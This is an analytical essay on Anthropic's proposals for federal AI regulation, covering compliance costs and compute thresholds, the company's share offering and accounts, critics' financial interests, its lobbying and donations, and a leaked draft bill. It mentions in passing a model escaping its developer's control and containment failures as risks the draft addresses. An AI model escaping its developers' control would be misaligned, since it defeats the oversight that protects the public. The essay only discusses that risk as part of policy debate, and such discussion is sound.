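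The exemption removes the burden from the company that Sacks describes but not from the mid-sized one, which still pays a share of revenue more than 80 times as large as the biggest company's. A business with revenue of $600 million is a more serious threat to Anthropic than one with $50 million, so an exemption can resolve the complaint about start-ups but only part of the complaint about competition. It also gives companies just below the threshold a reason to stop growing or to sell themselves to a larger company, because one that grows from $499 million to $501 million gains $2 million in revenue and takes on $20 million in costs. Duties that increase in steps would reduce this problem, and SB 53 partly takes this approach by imposing lighter requirements on smaller frontier developers.

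Revenue can also be a misleading measure of what a company can afford, because some AI companies sell little and spend large amounts of investors' money. For a laboratory with $50 million in revenue and a $1 billion research budget, the same $20 million is 40% of revenue but only 2% of the research budget.

Sacks's remark about a single model family also makes a separate argument about costs that recur with each model. If an assessment cost $500,000, a laboratory that released four models a year would pay $2 million, and a software company that made 200 custom models for its clients would pay $100 million. If the software company's revenue were too high for a revenue-based exemption, it would need a rule that exempted custom models.

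How much of the compliance cost would be fixed depends on the duty. Under Anthropic's June framework, a small company would pay nearly as much as a large one to write a safety framework, certify compliance each year and run an anonymous whistleblower channel. The security programme would probably cost more for a company with more staff and data centres to protect. Civil penalties would rise with global annual revenue, so a large company would pay more than a small one for the same violation.

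### Small, customised and open-weight models

The fixed-cost argument applies only to companies and models the law covers. Amodei's November outline covers companies at or near the frontier but gives no numerical threshold. The June framework would cover only developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* observed that this would capture only a small number of developers.

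Size limits of this kind have been part of Anthropic's proposals since at least July 2025, when its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* stated that the rules should not apply to "start-ups and very small companies". The table compares the limits in several laws and proposals.

| Law or proposal | Training compute | Size of company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's transparency framework, July 2025 | A threshold, without a figure | Revenue of about $100 million, or about $1 billion in research or capital spending |
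| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | 10²⁵ operations | AI revenue above $500 million, or more than $1 billion in research spending |
| Great American AI Act, a federal bill | Frontier models | Gross revenue above $500 million |
| Amodei's November outline | "At or near the frontier" | "At or near the frontier" |

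Between July 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic raised its proposed revenue threshold fivefold, which exempts more companies. But its compute threshold in June was a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so it covers smaller models. Anthropic had hinted at a reason when it endorsed SB 53, calling that law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations an acceptable starting point but warning that it might miss some powerful models. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* gives the 2025 figures, and Roll Call reports the threshold in the federal bill.

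Sacks is right that 10²⁵ operations no longer marks the frontier. He puts it about 100 times below the leading models, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI passed it with GPT-4 in 2023, and by the middle of 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. An Nvidia H100 chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about seven million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations, so at a rental price of $2 an hour the training run would cost roughly $14 million. A well-funded start-up could afford that, and it is less than the $20 million compliance cost in the illustration. A bill that used only the compute line would in time cover many companies far from the frontier, as Sacks warned, but the revenue and spending tests prevent this.

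*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, describing the October draft as a translation of the June framework's ideas into legislative language. Sacks focuses on the compute threshold, which is only half of the framework's definition. Under the full definition, a company that adapts a model to answer its customers' emails would face no duties, because it neither trains models of that size nor earns $500 million from AI. The same is true of nearly all the "long tail". If Congress gave the November proposals the June definition, they would not do what Sacks says on this point.

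The case is less clear for a large software company that passes the revenue test and fine-tunes an open-weight model, meaning that it trains an existing model further on its own data. Whether it "develops" a model above the compute line depends on whether the law also counts the original developer's training. SB 53 counts both the original run and later fine-tuning toward a model's compute. Kimi K2.5, for example, has about 32 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on roughly 30 trillion tokens (small pieces of text or images), according to its developer, Moonshot AI. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, that makes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a little below the June line. A company that trained the model much further could cross that line without building a large model from scratch.

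Anthropic's framework would require a covered company's six-monthly risk report to include every model the company offers to outsiders, even the small ones. Anthropic also expects the criteria for coverage to change. A government agency would review them at least once a year, and the framework suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. Sacks's word "eventually" therefore has some basis in Anthropic's text, although the framework would also put procedural and judicial limits on the agency's discretion.

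Open-weight models face a difficulty largely unrelated to compliance costs. Under the June framework, an agency could, in extreme cases, require a company to restrict access to a model already in use. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do this quickly, but one that has published the weights cannot recall the copies. Users can also train away the safeguards in a downloaded model, which makes it harder for the developer to show that the safeguards match the model's capabilities. A strict test could therefore stop a large American developer from publishing a powerful model that start-ups would have built on, even though the law placed no duty on those start-ups. They might turn to Chinese models instead. This indirect effect seems a stronger version of Sacks's objection than the one he made in November, because a revenue exemption does not remove it.

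VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates, by contrast, have long warned about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. If a small model could help someone make a biological weapon, the harm would be the same whatever the size of the company that trained it. Exempting small models would protect competition but accept some of this risk, while covering them would confirm much of what Sacks says about costs. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would handle this conflict better than one based on compute because it would exempt harmless custom models, but someone would still have to pay for testing to learn whether a model crossed it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American bills often combine a high compute threshold with thresholds for cost or revenue, which a company can check without testing its models.

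### Who would pay under each principle

Even if small companies escaped entirely, the rules could still favour Anthropic over its large rivals. The effect differs between the five principles.

Compulsory risk assessments would cost Anthropic relatively little, because it already publishes risk reports. A rival without the staff or procedures would have to hire people and set up a process. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, the requirement would raise the rival's costs more than Anthropic's, but that rival could have far more money than any start-up. The assessments would also cost more for a company that trained many frontier models than for one that trained a single model a year.

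Testing and auditing would probably burden companies mainly through delay. The company with the most customers waiting loses the most money when a release is blocked or postponed. But a company with several models on sale can still sell the others, while a newcomer whose only model is under review earns nothing in the meantime. The size of this effect depends on how quickly the agency and its licensed testers work.

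Anthropic has already accepted embedded evaluators, so a legal duty to do so would mostly burden its competitors. Any company gains this kind of advantage when the law starts to require what it already does. Other large companies do not seem to welcome such rules. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require big AI developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that the proposal had put Anthropic at odds with other big technology companies. If compulsory evaluation simply protected large companies from small ones, Google and OpenAI should want it too. Their disagreement with Anthropic counts against this simple version of the capture theory, but Anthropic could still gain at the expense of other large companies.

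The speed limit is the hardest to assess, because its effect on the leading company depends on the few words that define when it applies. Suppose company A finishes a new model on 1 January, company B finishes an equally capable one on 1 April, and the law imposes a 90-day wait before either may use its model to build a successor. If the wait applies whenever a company makes a model much stronger than its own previous one, A may begin on 1 April and B on 30 June, so A keeps its three-month lead. If the wait applies only to a model that advances the frontier of the whole industry, B does not have to wait, because A has already reached that level. Both companies may then begin on 1 April, and A loses its lead in research.

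Amodei's proposal for the law refers to models with "significantly greater capabilities", without specifying what they are compared with. Anthropic's voluntary version applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). If Congress copied that wording, the speed limit would apply mainly to whichever company was ahead. However, the voluntary wait is only 14 days, which Häggström calls hopelessly inadequate. If there were six more generations of models, as he assumes for illustration, the waits would total 84 days.

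A speed limit can hurt the leader even if it preserves the gap in months. When AI systems help build their successors, a company that is three months ahead can use that time to extend its lead, and a three-month lead matters more as progress speeds up. If a law slowed everyone equally, the same three months would represent a smaller difference in capability. The leader might still gain commercially, since it could sell its current model for longer before a better one replaced it. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, and Chinese companies would not have to wait. The speed limit also looks like a poor tool for keeping out American start-ups, because they would seldom have a model strong enough to trigger it and would find a slower frontier easier to catch.

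The first company to reach one of the thresholds in the last principle would have to invent the matching safeguards. If it published them, its rivals could copy them for less money, but if it kept them secret, or if they required a large specialist staff, the threshold would become a barrier to every company behind it. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees into alignment, security and safeguards, according to Parekh, so it would probably be among the companies best prepared to pass. A uniform cap on the computing power that companies use for research would restrict the largest users most and let smaller laboratories catch up to the limit. Amodei prefers thresholds, which would reward the kind of work in which Anthropic has invested most, so a sceptic can fairly say that his preference suits the company's interests.

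## Anthropic's commercial stake, and that of its critics

Amodei published the November essay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. To sell the shares, the company had to disclose what it earns and owes, so outsiders can now use those figures to test the claim that his advice suits its business.

### The share offering and the accounts

Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it was offering 980 million shares at $83 each. A day earlier, it had estimated a price between $70 and $78 in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company sold about 956 million of the shares for $79.4 billion before fees, and existing shareholders sold the rest. The price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

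Sales had grown twelvefold in a year. The second- and third-quarter figures below come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, which took them from the 2 November version of the filing. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | Loss of $1.7 billion |
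| April to June | $11.6 billion | Profit of $974 million |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | Loss of $567 million |

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. The filing also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the first-half loss was an accounting effect, because the company had to revalue notes it had issued to investors as its stock rose in value.

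The largest number in the filing is the roughly $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases that Anthropic has signed, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of sales, so the company has to keep growing quickly to pay for what it has ordered. In August, Reuters relayed a report that Anthropic expected to tell investors it saw more than $30 trillion in potential revenue, roughly the yearly output of the US economy. Such a figure estimates what all possible customers might spend and is not a forecast of one company's sales.

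In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, largely because it had focused early on business customers, but warned that the lead "could be fleeting". Fortune (2026) reported at about the same time that Anthropic's sales in May were running at $47 billion a year, and that investors had last valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Anthropic's lead looked weaker by autumn. Its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second, and Mowshowitz judged that it had struggled against OpenAI in those months. In late October, Parekh still put Anthropic ahead "for now", with OpenAI's own share offering expected in 2027. A company with a shrinking lead has more to gain from rules that hold back its rivals than one with a growing lead.

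### Karpf's conflict-of-interest argument

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, argued in September that this position disqualifies Amodei from designing the rules. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", citing the fact that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". In his view, all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and the company will revise any that get in its way. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf goes further, writing that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". He wants government to act as an adversary to AI companies, holding them liable when their products hack websites and enforcing the rules strictly enough that they fear being fined out of existence.

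Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluators. He says he keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that if evaluators earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if they earn the same, the money will have to come from people invested in the company. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He says bank examiners are different because the government requires them and can punish the bank.

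Amodei's November outline would make evaluators a legal requirement, which addresses the last point. The common industry fund Anthropic suggested in June would partly settle who pays them. Neither measure would stop an evaluator from hoping for a job at the company.

Karpf wrote that Anthropic had been profitable for two consecutive quarters, but the filing shows an operating profit only in the second. Adjusted figures that leave out some costs look better (Mowshowitz cites a margin of 11% for the third quarter). The error does little to weaken Karpf's argument, which depends more on Anthropic's commercial success than on its profits.

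The share offering is weaker evidence than he suggests. Amodei believes that a careful company at the frontier can push others to copy its practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top", and that it has more influence when it leads. He admits to "a real tension", because a leading company also accelerates the field. He would have reason to want the $79 billion whether he sincerely held this theory and needed it to stay at the front, or only wanted the money. Amodei also describes how interest and conscience could coincide. He says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is only his own account, but if it happens even occasionally, "cannot be aligned" is too strong.

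Karpf also predicted that the AI industry "isn't going to demand harsh penalties for itself". Ten weeks later, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to stop his own company from training a model, and for liability with no exemption for companies that comply with the law. Karpf could reply that these proposals put no burden on Anthropic until Congress acts.

### Who would benefit from the rules

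On 3 December, The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asked who "stands to benefit most" from Amodei's rules. Anthropic could gain if compliance costs kept out newcomers or burdened large rivals that do not yet meet the requirements. Customers might also trust AI more if the government tested it. According to Rijo, about 250 customers had each brought Anthropic more than $10 million over the previous twelve months, and buyers of that size have a lot to lose if a model misbehaves. However, a government test would reassure the customers of every company that passed it, so Anthropic might lose some of its advantage as the company known for caution.

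The possible losses are easier to put in dollars. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second quarter and the third. If a blocked or delayed model had held sales at the second-quarter level for three months, the company would have lost that amount. That is 270 times the $20 million annual compliance cost in the earlier illustration. The figure overstates the typical loss, because existing models also win new customers, but it suggests that delay could cost Anthropic far more than compliance would. A lawsuit over a serious accident could cost even more.

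The speed limit, a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, would also directly slow something Anthropic has told investors it needs. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and it expects to lose to its rivals without it.

Coordinated pacing would slow rivals' plans too, and much of the disagreement about Anthropic's interest is over how much this matters. Amodei wrote in September that such pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is a claim about relative position. Even if Anthropic kept its rank, a slower pace would reduce the growth that its shareholders have paid for and that its computing contracts are based on.

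According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's October filing to investors commits the company to embedded evaluators but treats the rest of pacing as workable only across the industry. Anthropic therefore told investors much what Amodei told Congress in November, apart from the modest steps it has since taken alone. Mowshowitz also complains that the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

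Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that risk warnings take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. The warnings include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and the possibility that the whole insurance industry could not cover a catastrophic accident. Companies write such warnings broadly, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of what management believes. Outside advisers have raised similar concerns. Rolfes, interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, listed legal liability and tighter regulation among the ways that misbehaving AI agents could hurt Anthropic's investors.

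Whether the rules would help Anthropic also depends on the alternative. The outline would bring the company real costs compared with no federal law, but it might save money compared with a stricter law from the Democrats who take over Congress in January. A company that expects regulation has a reason to propose its own version early, even if it would rather have none.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when trading opened on 30 November (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). They closed up 15.86% at $106.45, which added about $190 billion to the company's value (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*). A critic could take this as proof that investors expected Anthropic to profit from the plan.

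Too much else happened that day to draw that conclusion. The shares had dipped below the offer price the week before, and 정 thinks bargain hunters contributed to the rise. Reuters reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and cybersecurity stocks jumped. Alphabet, Google's parent company, gained 7.4%. The essay also combined proposals for a law with news about Anthropic's own plans, so even if investors had been reacting only to the essay, we couldn't tell which part they liked. At most, the price suggests that shareholders did not see the essay as a serious threat to the business.

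### What Anthropic has given up

Amodei claims that Anthropic has sacrificed revenue and part of its lead for its mission. He gives no amounts or examples and instead links to one of his posts on X.

The best-documented case is the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. In its filing, the company warns that customers may delay or forgo purchases because of the dispute, regardless of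 how the litigation ends.

Anthropic took a real commercial risk when it turned down a military contract. The refusal may also have won it customers and recruits who admired it, though that benefit is hard to estimate. Pacing requires a different kind of sacrifice because it would affect everything the company sells, whereas turning down a contract leaves it free to build its next model as fast as it likes.

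### What the critics have at stake

Critics of the plan may also have a commercial stake. David Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups. In November 2025, while he was still the White House's adviser on AI, the New York Times counted 708 technology investments among his holdings and linked at least 449 of them to AI. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest, and ethics waivers recorded that he had sold or was selling many AI-related assets. His holdings may have changed since then. But his objection to Amodei's plan is about compliance costs for young companies, and an investor in such companies gains if they avoid those costs.

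Nvidia earns about 90% of its revenue from data centres, so a cap on computing power for AI research would reduce demand for its main product. It has also wanted to sell more chips to China, while Amodei has campaigned for export controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. Five months later, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so it also stands to profit if Anthropic succeeds.

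Venture investors are similarly divided. Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's firm, led the first large funding round of Thinking Machines and backed Cursor. These are the two companies Sacks named as building on Chinese open models, and rules that discouraged releasing open models would hurt both. Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed, by contrast, invested in Anthropic.

Companies that publish their models' weights have the most direct interest, because they cannot recall a model that an agency decides to restrict. Meta released some of the most widely used open models. In November 2025 its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people so that open-source models would be "regulated out of existence". He was defending an approach to research that he had championed for years and on which Meta had spent billions of dollars.

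### Interest as a reason to check

Amodei's case and most of the cases against it come from parties with a financial interest, but that interest is not enough to refute their arguments. Rejecting a claim because of the speaker's situation, without examining the reasons given for it, is a mistake philosophers call the circumstantial ad hominem.

A person's stake in an issue affects how much weight their claims deserve. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. An expert with nothing at stake would warn about it 90% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. That expert's warning should raise the reader's estimate to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. An expert who profits from alarm might warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it were not, in which case the same calculation gives about 53%. The second expert's warning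 is very weak evidence, but it does not make the danger less likely. Likewise, an investor in start-ups might call compliance costs ruinous at almost any level, but they could still be ruinous.

By the same reasoning, statements that go against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. Amodei's refusal to ask for protection from lawsuits is one example. Sacks's willingness to accept transparency and auditing standards is another, since he has invested in the kind of companies that might have to meet them.

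The discount applies only to claims that people have to take on trust. Anyone can look up how many models exceed 10²⁵ operations, so Sacks's point about that threshold stands regardless of what he owns. Outsiders cannot so easily check Anthropic's statement to investors in early November that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Amodei's case for urgency relies heavily on claims of that kind, and the companies hold most of the evidence for them.

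## Anthropic's lobbying and its leaked draft bill

Anthropic has lobbied on AI legislation since 2024. Its record includes two California bills, a long dispute over preemption, more than $40 million in political donations and a draft federal bill that leaked in October 2026. Free-market critics cite this record to argue that the company is paying for rules that suit it, while safety advocates argue that it asks for strong laws in public and settles for weaker ones in private.

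### Two California bills

SB 1047, introduced by California state senator Scott Wiener in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. An early version let the state's attorney general sue to enforce any provision, even before any harm occurred. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked for "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". It argued that because catastrophes were still hypothetical and best practices still changing, the law should hold companies responsible for disasters they caused instead of prescribing how to prevent them. It also wanted a proposed state agency for frontier models dropped from the bill. Legislators adopted much of this in August. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

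Amodei gave his own account in a long post on X on 7 December 2026, replying to Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), who had argued that Anthropic's conduct did not match its stated positions. 凤凰网科技 published a full Chinese translation of the post in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026).

Amodei writes that he spent many hours a day on SB 1047 for several weeks, while running a company of 500 people. He concluded that a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral, and that all the large companies, which did not yet include Anthropic, detested the bill. He drafted several alternative designs and most of the letter proposing amendments, then tried to persuade the industry to soften its opposition. He thinks he nearly succeeded, but the companies still found the amended bill too strict. He says one investor made mafia-style threats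 to get Anthropic to oppose it outright.

He also read public choice theory, the economics of self-interest in politics, to test the charge of regulatory capture. He decided that capture was real in some industries but that the way critics applied the idea to AI made almost no sense. He does not explain how he reached that view.

Amodei believes that safety advocates pushed too strong a bill in 2024 and turned it into a factional fight on social media, which helped create the coalition against regulation that shaped policy in 2025 and 2026. An advocate could answer that compromise did not save the bill, since Newsom vetoed it even after legislators accepted much of what Anthropic wanted.

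Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's narrower successor bill, in September 2025. Amodei has since defended that decision differently to different critics. In October 2025, he responded to David Sacks's accusations by emphasizing that Anthropic had withheld support until the bill exempted all but the biggest developers, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. In his reply to Bullock, he emphasized that Anthropic had earlier written a stronger draft and that the bill's author had to compromise to keep at least one other large company neutral. The two accounts are compatible because a bill can be strict with large developers and still exempt small ones.

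### Preemption and the states

In May 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*, reported that Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress to vote against it. This annoyed White House officials at a time when other AI companies wanted closer ties with the government. In a New York Times essay on 5 June, Amodei called for federal transparency rules instead of a freeze, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate removed the freeze on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

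The administration tried again that autumn. Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led a push to add preemption to the annual defence bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Congress left it out. Sacks and Anthropic had therefore opposed each other on preemption long before the November essay.

Anthropic's opposition to the freeze reveals little about its motives. A company would have opposed a measure that blocked AI regulation whether it sincerely wanted regulation or hoped regulation would burden its rivals.

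Amodei says the passage of SB 53 allowed Anthropic to promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. Anthropic split from Google and OpenAI on the Massachusetts proposal, which The Information said could set a new standard for AI regulation. Amodei also claims a key role in passing the Illinois law, which he considers the strongest in the country.

### Lobbying and political donations

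Anthropic spends less on conventional lobbying than its critics might suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, a record for the two companies, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia. Lobbying by AI companies jumped again in the third quarter as they faced criticism from both parties, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. But Meta spent the most of the large technology companies that quarter, $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

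Anthropic has given much more money to Public First Action, a political group that two former members of Congress launched in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Leading the Future, which generally opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm has invested in OpenAI. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and announced another $20 million on 22 July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026) reported in July that Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections) that supports AI safeguards.

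The $40 million is a large sum for a technology policy debate, but Anthropic took in about that much every five hours in the third quarter.

Public First Action lobbies officials and supports two political committees that give money to candidates. According to Reuters, the recipients include Republican Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma, and Brian Poindexter, a Democrat running for the House in Ohio. Anthropic said the group could not use the July donation to influence any candidate's election. Such a restriction has limited effect, because a donation that pays for a group's other work can free other donors' money for campaigns.

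The best-known contest between the two sides was a Democratic primary in New York. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, a New York Post article by Earle (2026), reports that Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee supporting Alex Bores, as part of a $10 million effort by groups linked to Anthropic. Leading the Future attacked Bores, who lost to Micah Lasher. Earle also reports that some lawmakers suspect Anthropic of using safety to shut out competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

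In October, Anthropic also announced a "presidential engagement" programme to advise candidates on AI policy before the 2028 presidential election (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*). The programme is advocacy as well as education, because the company wants serious candidates in both parties to understand the technology and also "the case for governing it well".

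### The October draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, wrote that Anthropic, long seen as the safety-promoting developer, was now "on the defensive".

Under the leaked draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the risk met several conditions, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, and had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The government could not block a model likely to cause a financial crash through ordinary trading, however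 large the losses.

The word "imminent" would have excluded much of what worries Amodei. The swarm of AI agents he warned about in September was a foreseeable risk, but he put it six to twelve months away. A court might well decide that this was not imminent. The incident that prompted his warning did too little damage to meet the threshold.

To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. No other agency or official could suspend a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, Hashim reports, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model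 available.

Outside evaluators would check the companies' models and practices. They would register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves, without having to meet any standards or hold a licence. A company could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That rule would prevent a company from buying a favourable result, but not from hiring a more lenient evaluator the next time. Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

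An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would still have to prepare its petition and persuade a judge, so the model could remain in use for some time after the evaluator reported the risk.

The draft would preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, but not laws on child safety or civil rights. Hashim lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it would preempt. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and, by Amodei's account, had played a key part in passing SB 315. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder than under existing law to get a court order against a dangerous model.

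Many safety advocates already saw preemption as a reason to reject an otherwise good bill. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called another proposal, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged it harmful on balance because it preempted so many state laws.

Under the leaked draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, Hashim writes. Because the draft would also preempt state laws, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Anthropic had taken the opposite view when it endorsed SB 53 a year earlier, writing that regulators "should have the ability to update rules as needed".

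Hashim saw some improvements in the draft over the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. The draft had good provisions on company security and addressed containment failures and the risks of automating AI research. But Hashim thought its weaknesses mattered much more, and attributed them to Anthropic becoming preoccupied with protecting itself from government after its treatment by the Trump administration.

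### Two complaints that pull apart

Safety advocates objected that the draft would make dangerous models harder to stop, while critics on the right objected to Anthropic's role in writing the law. Terry, for instance, complained in National Review that Amodei wanted the government to impose regulations he had designed.

Fixing one problem with the bill would not fix the other. Licensed evaluators, lower thresholds and more deference to the Commerce Department would satisfy many of the safety advocates, but would give officials the kind of power Sacks distrusts. If congressional staff wrote the same bill without Anthropic's help, the complaint about authorship would disappear, but it would be no easier to stop a dangerous model.

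Some of the clauses that angered safety advocates might appeal to a conservative wary of regulators. They would require the government to get a judge's approval and show a specific and serious danger, and they would bar the agency from expanding its own powers. Sacks himself thought some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

Interest groups often give legislators draft text. The American Legislative Exchange Council has supplied conservative state lawmakers with model bills for decades, so it would be inconsistent to object only when an AI company does it. The complaint is more persuasive when it is about Anthropic's total influence, since the company supplies draft text, funds political groups and knows more about its models than any legislator.

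One report suggests that this influence reaches the Senate leadership. In late October, Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, relayed a report by the political news outlet Punchbowl that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill on advanced AI. According to Punchbowl's sources, disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. If the report is accurate, it is evidence that Anthropic had influence, but not of whether the company used it to seek a stronger bill or a weaker one.

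### Anthropic's first reply

Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics within days. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Cimino says the company shared the text with a small number of congressional offices that wanted to see its June framework as a bill. The text did not cover everything Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were too new.

Cimino conceded the most on preemption. He called the draft's wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He maintained that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and come only with a very strong federal standard. He also pointed out that the draft preserved liability under state common law.

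He defended the use of courts, saying that stopping a model is a substantial power that the government could abuse. He argued that courts should act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent dangers in the workplace, but that the standard of proof should not be so high that the government never uses the power. The draft would leave the government's national security powers and export controls in place. He said Anthropic had taken the damage threshold from California law, though it was "probably time to re-evaluate" it.

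The comparison with California's SB 53 is weaker than it looks because the two texts use similar figures for different purposes. SB 53 uses them to define the catastrophic risks that companies must assess and plan for, so a high threshold lets companies leave smaller risks out of their plans. Anthropic's draft would use them to decide when the government could intervene, so a high threshold would prevent the government from stopping a model even when it knew of a smaller danger.

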